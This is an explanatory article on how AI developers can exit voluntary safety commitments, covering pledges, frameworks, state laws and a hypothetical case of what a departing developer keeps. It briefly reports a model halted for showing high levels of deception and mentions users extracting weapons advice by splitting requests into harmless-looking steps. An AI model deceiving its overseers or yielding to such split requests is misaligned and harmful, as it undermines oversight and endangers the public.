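# Leaving a voluntary AI safety agreement while keeping the capabilities built under it

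## Safety agreements and the ways a developer can leave them

A safety agreement is a commitment by an AI developer to limit, test or oversee its own work. A developer can make one alone, with other developers or with a government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies that build the most capable models have signed or published many of these commitments since 2023. Most are voluntary, and a developer can usually drop them without notice or penalty. It then keeps the models it has built, the knowledge of its staff and whatever other parties shared with it while the commitment was in place.

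Exit means ending one's duties under such an agreement, whether by giving notice, rewriting the commitment or no longer following it. Treaties between states usually have rules for this, but company commitments mostly don't, so it is often unclear whether a developer has left and who has a right to complain.

### Who can object when a developer leaves

The loosest arrangement is a developer's own safety framework, a published policy on what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described these frameworks as if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. Its example is a model that could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The frameworks of that year varied a good deal in firmness. OpenAI's ruled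 out further development of any model that still scored above "high" on its risk scale after mitigation. Google DeepMind's let the company choose mitigations case by case. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company could either pause or "implement additional protocols".

A company addresses such a framework to the public at large, so nobody in particular holds it as a promise. Employees, customers and journalists can protest when the company changes it. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and give reasons for material changes, but a company that gives its reasons may still weaken its framework.

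In a joint public pledge, several developers sign one text, usually with a government as host. The White House's 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments* contain eight promises, including adversarial testing before major releases, sharing information about dangerous capabilities, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone with a copy can run and modify it). The companies intended the pledge to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The text has no provision on leaving, no notice requirement and no penalty.

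Sixteen companies made a firmer-sounding pledge at the Seoul summit in May 2024 not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The White House accord of September 2026 is the same sort of pledge, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives a first set of deadlines for it. In all of these pledges, companies owe the duty to the host government and the public, and the host government can do little more than object if a company leaves.

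A testing agreement is made with a specific party. Around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) test their models before release. The institute expects access before release and knows when a developer has not provided it, so it can object more easily than the audience of a public pledge. However, the arrangement was voluntary, and the institute could not compel anyone to comply.

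The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives signatories a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that leaves the code still has those duties and must show compliance by other means, and the European Commission can object and impose fines. Leaving the code probably frees a developer from less than leaving any other commitment that developers have signed.

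A pacing agreement is an agreement among developers or states to slow or cap the development of more capable AI. Among developers, it is still only a proposal. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need, because the world lacks them. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

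OpenAI's proposed common limits for training would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a chunk of text). Lower perplexity means better prediction. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit than they are. A developer that rejects perplexity as a measure on such grounds can in effect leave the agreement by passing the limit and denying that it has broken any commitment.

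To whom a developer would owe the duty under a pacing agreement depends on the design. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, goes through several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. It owes nothing to its competitors.
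- Each developer signs a contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The auditor could object to a breach.
- The developers sign a formal agreement with one another, and every signatory could object.

Felstead argues that US antitrust law treats a unilateral pause very differently from a formal agreement to pause. Courts normally condemn an agreement among competitors to restrict output without asking whether it had a good reason, so a formal agreement carries the most risk. A unilateral pause raises little concern because it involves no agreement. The terms that would make a pause hold (firm commitment, notification, verification, consequences for defectors) would also prove in court that an agreement existed. If he is right, current law pushes developers towards the arrangements that are easiest to leave. He thinks a statute requiring developers to stop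 at set thresholds would largely remove the problem, but he sees no sign of one coming soon.

Treaties bind states and reach developers only through domestic law. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty similar to a draft by Scher and colleagues (2025), in which the NATO members and China would cap the computing power used to train an AI model. The states would owe this duty to one another, and each developer would owe its duty to its own government. Other states could object to a withdrawal. A company could not withdraw by itself, but if its government left the treaty and repealed the domestic rule, the company would no longer be bound, even if it had not asked to be released.

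### Five ways out

A party can stop being bound by an agreement in at least five ways, only some of which look like leaving. The treaty examples below come from Finke's survey of earlier agreements on weapons and the environment.

- Formal withdrawal. A party gives notice under the agreement's own terms. The United States has done this twice under the Paris Agreement on climate change, which requires a year's notice.
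- Expiry. The agreement reaches its end date or a condition that ends it. New START, the US–Russian treaty on nuclear arms, has run out. The White House commitments contain a condition of this sort, since the companies meant them to lapse once regulation arrived.
- Rewriting. The party changes the text until the awkward duty is gone, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause from its own policy.
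- Suspension. The party stops performing but does not renounce the agreement. Russia suspended its participation in New START before the treaty expired, alleging American non-compliance.
- Quiet non-compliance. The party stops performing, or never starts, and announces nothing. New national climate plans under the Paris Agreement were due in February 2025; by that September only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one.

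There is also a case of quiet non-compliance among AI developers. Computer Weekly cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had yet to give the UK institute access. This account is second-hand and describes one moment, so it does not show that the companies had decided to break the agreement. They may have been slow or still negotiating terms, and that ambiguity makes quiet non-compliance an easy way to leave an agreement.

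Suppose a developer has promised to stop training any model that could guide a novice to a weapon of mass destruction until its safeguards pass an outside test. A new model has the capability, and its safeguards fail the test. The developer could publish a new version of its policy under which it need only "take account of" the result. It could announce that it is suspending the requirement because a less careful rival is ahead. Or it could keep training and never arrange a second test. In each case, training continues and the company remains a listed signatory. Because it never gives notice of withdrawal, any notice period in the agreement would not begin.

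Commitments that a developer makes to itself are even harder for outsiders to observe. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

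Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile newsletter commentary, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its security work is good enough to resume. The newsletter concedes that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

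Giving outside evaluators access to the company partly addresses the complaint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving them roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether the company keeps its commitments. Two months later, he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this work had begun. Someone with that access could presumably see when a training run starts but could not prevent it, and Amodei describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral.

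### Leaving and keeping

Retention means keeping and using, after leaving an agreement, what a developer built or learned while the agreement applied. This includes model weights, information from others, and the methods, code and staff experience that let a developer build or improve models. Under the White House commitments, for instance, companies join a forum that can share information on advances in frontier capabilities and on attempts to get around safeguards. The text does not cover what a company may do with that information once it stops honouring the other commitments.

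Whether a developer may leave an agreement is a separate question from what it may use afterwards. In ordinary employment, for example, an engineer can resign whenever she likes but has no right to take her employer's trade secrets. An AI safety agreement could likewise make it easy for a developer to leave but hard to keep the capabilities built under it, or the reverse.

Most existing rules deal only with leaving. For example, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose relevant articles Finke quotes, sets the default rules between states. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Under Article 62, a state may invoke an unforeseen change of circumstances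 only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms the duties it still has to perform. Finke finds it hard to predict what would meet that test for AI, but describes one likely scenario, in which a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of overtaking those inside. None of the three articles covers what a departing state may do with what it has built.

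The second question matters more because a developer can generally keep improving its models under a safety agreement. Finke notes that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. In an invented example, a cap holds every training run at its present size for two years. Better algorithms double what a run of that size can achieve each year, and the developer's stock of chips triples over the two years. The cap slows the developer throughout, but by the end its best model still achieves four times as much as the original run. As soon as the cap ends, the developer can train on all its chips, which raises the figure to twelve times.

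Anthropic's delay is a small real-world example. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research has continued and will make up part of the lost time. The same article reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, eleven days before the announcement. Anthropic has made a real sacrifice by moving dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than a hundred other employees following, though the engineers can move back.

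The effect of the delay is disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) estimates a much smaller effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In his group's forecasting model, a six-week pretraining delay with research continuing postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he suspects is slightly too low. Amodei is considering the company's place in the race, while Lifland, who wants a far longer slowdown, is estimating when the danger arrives. Lifland's figure is a model output and therefore uncertain, but if it is roughly right, a developer that ended such a delay would have lost very little of the know-how it would have gained without it.

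What a developer keeps after leaving an agreement therefore depends partly on what the agreement restricts. In the same model, a rule that Anthropic is trying out has a larger effect. Under this rule, the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at more capable successors. If the rule applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. Such a rule slows the growth of know-how, while postponing a training run mostly does not.

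### What has been written about exit

Finke observes that the way AI safety agreements weaken or end "has received little attention", since early work concentrated on the restrictions. His July 2026 workshop paper is about states, and asks when a treaty's limits should loosen and on what terms a country might withdraw. None of the older treaties he surveyed specifies criteria that would end the whole treaty, and they mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the goal has been met.

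Only some of this reasoning about states applies to companies. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation, and the same seems broadly true of developers that sign voluntary pledges. The default rule on leaving is different, because a state that joins a treaty with no exit clause is presumed to be bound by it, whereas a company that signs a pledge with no exit clause is, for practical purposes, free to leave. Governments can also turn a company's promise into law, while states have no comparable authority above them. The most direct guidance on whether companies can keep capabilities after leaving comes from contract law, which has long dealt with parties that leave a joint project knowing more than when they joined.

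## How developers have left or loosened commitments so far

AI developers have rarely needed to withdraw from a safety commitment. Few of the documents they have signed since 2023 contain duties so firm that a company would have to withdraw to avoid them, and a developer can revise its own policy if it finds it inconvenient. Most cases so far therefore involve promises that companies rewrote or have not visibly kept.

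### Terms on duration, change and exit

Congress has not passed the regulation that would end the 2023 White House commitments, so read literally they still apply more than three years later, even though the administration that hosted them has left office. President Biden followed the commitments with an executive order, which Trump overrode after taking office. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the commitments, told Sanger (2026) that the Biden administration knew from the start that voluntary pledges would not be enough.

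A developer may be able to avoid much of the pledge without leaving it. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the company's "current most advanced model". It is unclear from the text whether "current" refers to the day of signing or the day of each release. If it refers to the day of signing, the pledge covers almost everything a large developer releases today. Under the other reading, a company could release a model slightly weaker than its best one without doing any of the promised adversarial testing.

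The pledge also requires companies to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property and to guard them like their most valuable trade secrets. This is a rule against theft, and it presupposes that the company owns the weights.

The 2024 Seoul commitments come closer to setting a real limit. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep the risk below them. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the commitments allow its approach to change as the science does if it publicly explains why. So a developer whose next model will cross a threshold can raise the threshold, explain the change publicly, and still comply with the commitments.

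*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* has no end date and no procedure for withdrawing. The copy in AGORA (2024), a database of AI governance documents, lists the original sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Google, Samsung and Zhipu. The update log on the UK government's copy (2024) records only that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI has the clearest exit term. A signatory may withdraw its signature at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text, so a company can also decline a stricter version. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers told they can opt out*, reported that companies may sign individual chapters. They then cannot use the chapters they left out to show that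 they comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. In 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, which it says gives them more predictability and less paperwork. A company that withdraws loses these benefits but can keep using and selling its models as long as they meet the requirements of the Act.

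### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its substance. Each company is to:

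- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

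The quoted passages contain no exit term, end date, amendment procedure or penalty. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that the document has no legal weight and says only that companies "should" adopt the four layers. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the government announced no enforcement mechanism. "Morally binding" is Trump's phrase. He also told reporters that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

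The accord is firmer than the 2023 pledge in one respect, since new regulation would automatically end the commitment in the pledge but not the one in the accord. The accord's signers declare that their companies are committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", and they allow that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

However, the accord requires much less than the Seoul commitments did. Companies must monitor their models and fix the problems they find, but the quoted terms set no level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. A developer could receive a damning audit, pass it to its board committee, begin a long programme of repairs and train a larger model a month later. It could still fairly claim to have complied, so it would have little reason to leave.

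The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that the accord's four steps do not go much further than existing commitments, since Anthropic and OpenAI had recently promised to embed outside evaluators. Sanger credits the accord with one advance over 2023, a commitment to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle. The wording in The Western Journal is looser, and an auditor who visits once a year and reports to the board would satisfy it.

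On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on dates. CNA gives the White House's account:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

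Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the December announcement should include a timetable for technical controls in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity. The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

These dates make quiet non-compliance easier to spot. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas "robust internal controls" could describe almost anything. The weakness is that companies write the minimum standards with one another, and committees of their own boards decide whether they have complied. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. The published milestones set no consequence for missing a date.

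Google and Meta have not signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a further declaration backed by six countries and ten AI companies. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the ten companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. A duty to shut down a running system would restrict a developer's use of a model it already has, more directly than any of the earlier joint pledges did. It is not yet clear how anyone would enforce it.

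### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required safeguards, and committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not meet the next level's requirements in time. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic stated this commitment more generally, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

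The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its commitments substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. The 2024 version allowed loosening in less extreme circumstances. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might reduce its own requirements, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to regulate.

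Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves many stricter safeguards into the second group. The company replaced fixed requirements with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It would still consider delaying development if the risk of catastrophe were significant, but only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors.

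Anthropic gave several reasons. Testing had proved less decisive than it had hoped, so months could pass without anyone being able to show whether a model was dangerous. Governments had not followed with rules. Some of the higher safeguards, especially security against the most capable states, were probably beyond any one company. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. On this view, if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace and the world is no safer.

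Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, replied in the same article that the change could have a "frog-boiling" effect. A fixed threshold makes a developer decide on a particular day, whereas with periodic risk reports, danger can rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument is strongest if a pause by Anthropic would not have influenced anyone else, which is hard to know because the company never had to pause under the old policy. But the new condition is a very weak commitment. Amodei himself says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the significant lead that would trigger a delay will seldom exist, and Anthropic judges whether it does. The six-week pretraining delay announced in November shows that the company may still hold back when nothing obliges it to. In February, however, outsiders lost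 a stated rule they could cite if they thought it should have held back and it did not.

Anthropic kept every Claude model it had trained under earlier versions of its policy, and all the methods it had used to train and secure them. Critics complained about the broken promise, but no prominent critic seems to have argued that the company should give anything up. The old policy would have offered little support for that argument. One rule required Anthropic to delete a dangerous model's weights if it could not protect the model even with interim measures, and to keep them deleted until it could improve its security. The company expected to need this rule rarely, if ever, and rewriting the policy did not trigger it.

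### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI took a different route in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for its most capable models. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed;
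- acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level than the rival's.

The argument is much the same as the one in Anthropic's 2024 exception. If a competitor releases a model that can give novices real help with a biological weapon, and its filters are easy to get around, anyone who wants that help can already get it. Releasing a second model with somewhat better filters would then add little danger, and withholding it would only send customers to the less careful company.

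This works reasonably well when one developer faces one reckless rival, but less well once several developers adopt the same clause. The first company to release a weakly protected system lets every other company lower its safeguards towards that level. Each can truthfully say that its own change adds little to total risk, even if the changes together add a lot. The conditions slow this down, especially the requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met three of the four conditions, and outsiders can easily verify only the public acknowledgement.

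OpenAI's clause also sets no date or condition for restoring the original requirements if the rival later improves its safeguards or withdraws its model. OpenAI would keep any models and customers it gained in the meantime.

Adding the clause did not by itself release OpenAI from any requirement, but other changes in the same revision took effect at once. For instance, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk under the framework and left it to other company policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company had also quietly dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models (versions trained further for a particular purpose). As with Anthropic, the objections were about safeguards. OpenAI kept its existing models and training methods, and critics did not object to that.

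OpenAI has also restrained itself without a rival forcing it to. According to Sanger, it ended work on a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after the model showed high levels of what the company classes as deception. OpenAI lost a product, but its researchers still know how they built the model and presumably now know more about what went wrong.

### How well companies kept the 2023 pledge

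Outsiders can compare the old and new versions of a rewritten commitment, but it is harder to find out whether companies carry out promises whose wording stays the same. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues presented at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, is the most systematic attempt. It breaks the eight White House commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and grades all sixteen companies that had signed by 2024 on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct.

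The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect unreleased model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on it because they had disclosed nothing that counted, so the other five averaged about 54%, close to the overall average.

The study is good evidence that signatories do not show their compliance, but weaker evidence that they fail to comply. A company that protects its weights well without disclosing it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Secrecy is also easier to justify for security measures than for most of the other commitments. The sixteen companies include some, such as Adobe and Salesforce, that never developed frontier models and for which some of the commitments matter less.

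Even so, the low scores matter for exit, because a company can abandon a promise without harming its reputation if outsiders cannot tell whether it kept the promise. No company lost its place on the list because of a low score, and the pledge contains no way to remove a signatory.

### Laws that limit silent exit

Several laws make it risky for a developer to abandon a commitment while claiming to keep it. These laws mostly govern what the company says and publishes, so they create more legal risk for quiet non-compliance than for an open change of policy.

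California's SB 53 has the most specific rules. A large developer that makes a material change to its published framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is complying, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its stock-market listing.

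The first public dispute under SB 53 was over how to interpret a developer's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that also had a high degree of autonomy, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Because SB 53 holds developers to commitments they write themselves, a developer can weaken its legal duties by wording them loosely.

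A developer can decide which of its promises the law covers. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it could drop the pledge to pause from the voluntary policy without changing the compliance framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law requires a developer to surrender or stop using a model it trained under a framework it has since weakened.

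Securities law applies to developers that sell shares to the public. A listed company that tells investors it follows a safety policy after it has stopped doing so may have to compensate those who bought shares in reliance on the statement. Companies can reduce this risk by warning investors in advance. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. A similar warning that safety policies may change would make a later change harder to challenge. Investors are also unlikely to ask a company to give up its capabilities, since they paid for them.

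The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Trump did not include the FTC among the agencies he said would deal with AI misuse, which Duball notes were the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. A developer that keeps advertising a safety test it no longer runs would be an obvious target, but one that announces it has stopped testing would be much harder to pursue because its statement is true. Deception law therefore gives departing developers a reason to rewrite their promises openly.

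The FTC's law is the only one of these that has been used to limit what a company may keep. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then changed its privacy policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. The settlement barred it from applying such changes to earlier data without customers' consent and made it hand over the money it had earned from the rentals. In 2021 the FTC went further with Everalbum, a photo-storage app that had misled users about facial recognition, and made it delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

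Both cases depended on customers handing something over because of the promise. This could matter to a developer that promised not to train on its users' conversations and then did so. A promise to test a model or pause training is different, because the developer would normally have obtained its data, chips and staff without making that promise. The FTC might still penalise the false statement, but it would struggle to show that the developer obtained the model through the deception.

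## What a departing developer keeps

Three hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sign an 18-month pacing agreement. It caps the computing power each may use to train a model. Each developer tests its own models for dangerous capabilities and sends the other two the results, along with reports of any serious incidents. A shared auditor checks that training runs stay under the cap. Cedar finishes a new model within the rules in month 9 and leaves the agreement at the end of month 12. Like nearly all real agreements so far, this one doesn't specify what a departing developer may keep.

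### What Cedar has when it leaves

Cedar's assets differ a good deal in how easily anyone could take them back, or even find them.

| What Cedar has | Can anyone identify it? | Can Cedar return or delete it? | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, they are files | It can delete them | Only for copies the outsider knows about |
| Code and written training methods | Partly, since old and new code run together | It can delete files, but its engineers could rewrite much of the code | Only with access to Cedar's systems |
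| Staff knowledge | Hardly | No | Hardly |
| Chips and data centres | Yes | It can sell them or switch them off | Yes, with inspections |
| Incident reports and test results from Alder and Birch | Yes, if someone kept a log | It can return the documents but not the lessons | For the documents, in part |
| Public trust | Roughly, through surveys and sales | No | Only roughly |
| Legal benefits of membership | Yes | They can end on exit | Yes |

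The auditor can confirm that Cedar has wiped the model weights from a particular server, but cannot confirm that no other copy exists. To identify the weights, the auditor can record a fingerprint of each file (a short code computed from the file's contents). The fingerprint stops matching as soon as Cedar trains the model a little further, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. Cedar could also train a new model to imitate the old one's answers, a technique known as distillation, and then truthfully report that it had deleted the old one.

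Outsiders can check chips much more easily, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on this. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so governments could trace them through sales, power consumption and inspections. Under the draft, nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to tell whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

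The same draft also restricts research, but its checks on research are much weaker. They include interviews and whistleblowers, which might expose a forbidden project but can't remove the knowledge engineers already have. Scher and colleagues also write about states, which have police and intelligence agencies. Alder and Birch could inspect Cedar only as far as a contract or a regulator allowed, and any right of inspection in the agreement would normally lapse when Cedar left.

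Inspections can add to what a departing developer knows. Scher and colleagues accept that verification under their treaty might leak sensitive information. If Alder, Birch and Cedar sent their own engineers to inspect one another's data centres, Cedar would still know whatever its engineers had noticed there after it left. A shared auditor would avoid most of this problem, but Cedar could still learn from the others by hiring their staff. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, enforces almost no non-compete agreements, so Cedar could recruit an Alder engineer the week after leaving. She would bring her experience, though trade-secret law would forbid her to bring Alder's files.

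Incident reports and test results are the only assets on the list that clearly came from the other developers. Companies promised in the 2023 White House pledge to share material like this. Suppose Birch reports that users obtained weapons advice from its model by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps, and explains how it trained the model to notice this. Cedar applies the same fix to its own model. When Cedar leaves the agreement, it can delete Birch's report, but the fix stays in its model, and its staff still know how to attack any Birch model that lacks the fix.

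It may also be hard to reconstruct which company received what information. Five days after the White House announcement, four of the seven original signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among them, but Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* suggested that these three might still share information on a more limited or ad hoc basis. An informal call between two researchers leaves a much poorer record than a shared archive. A company that dropped the pledge could presumably stay in the forum and keep receiving material.

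Cedar cannot return the public trust it gained by signing. A hospital that chose Cedar's model partly because Cedar had signed may have a three-year contract, and it probably won't cancel in month 12. Legal benefits are easier to end, because a government grants them and can tell who is still a member. For example, Ee and O'Brien suggested that White House support for information sharing might ease fears that antitrust law would limit cooperation on safety. Cedar would lose any such reassurance for future exchanges, but it would keep what it had already learned.

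### How much of it came from the agreement

Even a complete inventory would not solve the attribution problem, which is to determine how much of Cedar's position at exit is due to the agreement. Cedar has Birch's reports because of the agreement. It found better training algorithms despite the agreement, which was supposed to slow that kind of progress but restricted only large training runs. It would have had its newest data centre anyway, because it ordered the centre before it signed. The month-9 model depends on all three. The answer changes with the baseline, meaning the situation we compare Cedar's position with.

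On an invented capability index, Cedar's best model scored 100 on the day Cedar signed the agreement, and the month-9 model scores 140.

- If the baseline is what Cedar had at entry, it has gained 40 points, and the whole model is new.
- If the baseline is what Cedar would have had without the agreement, it has lost ground. With no cap on training it would have reached 160, so the agreement has cost it 20 points.
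- If the baseline is the same model built without shared material, Cedar has gained 6 points. Alder had described a training run that failed, which saved Cedar from making the same mistake. Without that warning, the model would have scored 134.

Alder could therefore demand the whole model, Cedar could reply that the agreement had only held it back, and an arbitrator could put the others' contribution at 6 points, even if all three agreed on the facts.

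The entry baseline is the easiest to use. On the first day, the auditor lists every model each developer has, and anything not on the list counts as new. However, a rule that took everything new would also take work that Cedar did alone, which gives developers a strong reason not to sign. It would also encourage them to rush to finish their next models before signing so that those models make the list.

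Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. Cedar would say it had been about to make rapid progress, and Alder would say it had not. Lifland had to use a forecasting model to estimate the effect of even Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, and a year of work at three companies would be much harder to reconstruct. The answer also depends on whether Cedar's progress is measured on its own or relative to Alder's. Suppose Alder's best model scores 145 in month 12 but would have reached 185 without the cap. The agreement would then have lowered Cedar's score by 20 points but improved its competitive position, because it would trail Alder by 5 points instead of 25.

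The shared-material baseline is probably the fairest, since Alder and Birch have a good claim to what they contributed and little claim to what Cedar worked out by itself. But nobody can delete 6 points from a model, so Cedar would have to train it again without Alder's warning, using engineers who already know what the warning said. Under a rule based on shared material, a developer would therefore have to either give up any model that used such material or keep the model and pay for the contribution. The FTC took the first approach in the Everalbum case, but Everalbum had built its algorithms directly from users' photos. Taking a large model because one report had saved its developer some time would be much harsher.

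Attribution matters mainly for fairness and much less for danger. If the month-9 model can guide a novice to a biological weapon, it is just as dangerous whether Cedar owes the others 6 points or nothing. An agreement meant to keep dangerous models out of use needs a rule based on what a model can do, since a record of who contributed to it won't help much.

### Safety work that also improves the model

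Much of the safety work that developers do also makes their products better, so negotiators would struggle to separate it from capability work. If they could, letting a departing developer keep its safety work and restricting only its capability work would be a sensible way to avoid some of these problems.

Human-feedback training is the best-known case. People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Developers use this method to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. But people comparing two answers to a programming question usually prefer the code that runs, so the same training rewards both competence and good behaviour. Cedar could not easily remove one of these effects without removing the other.

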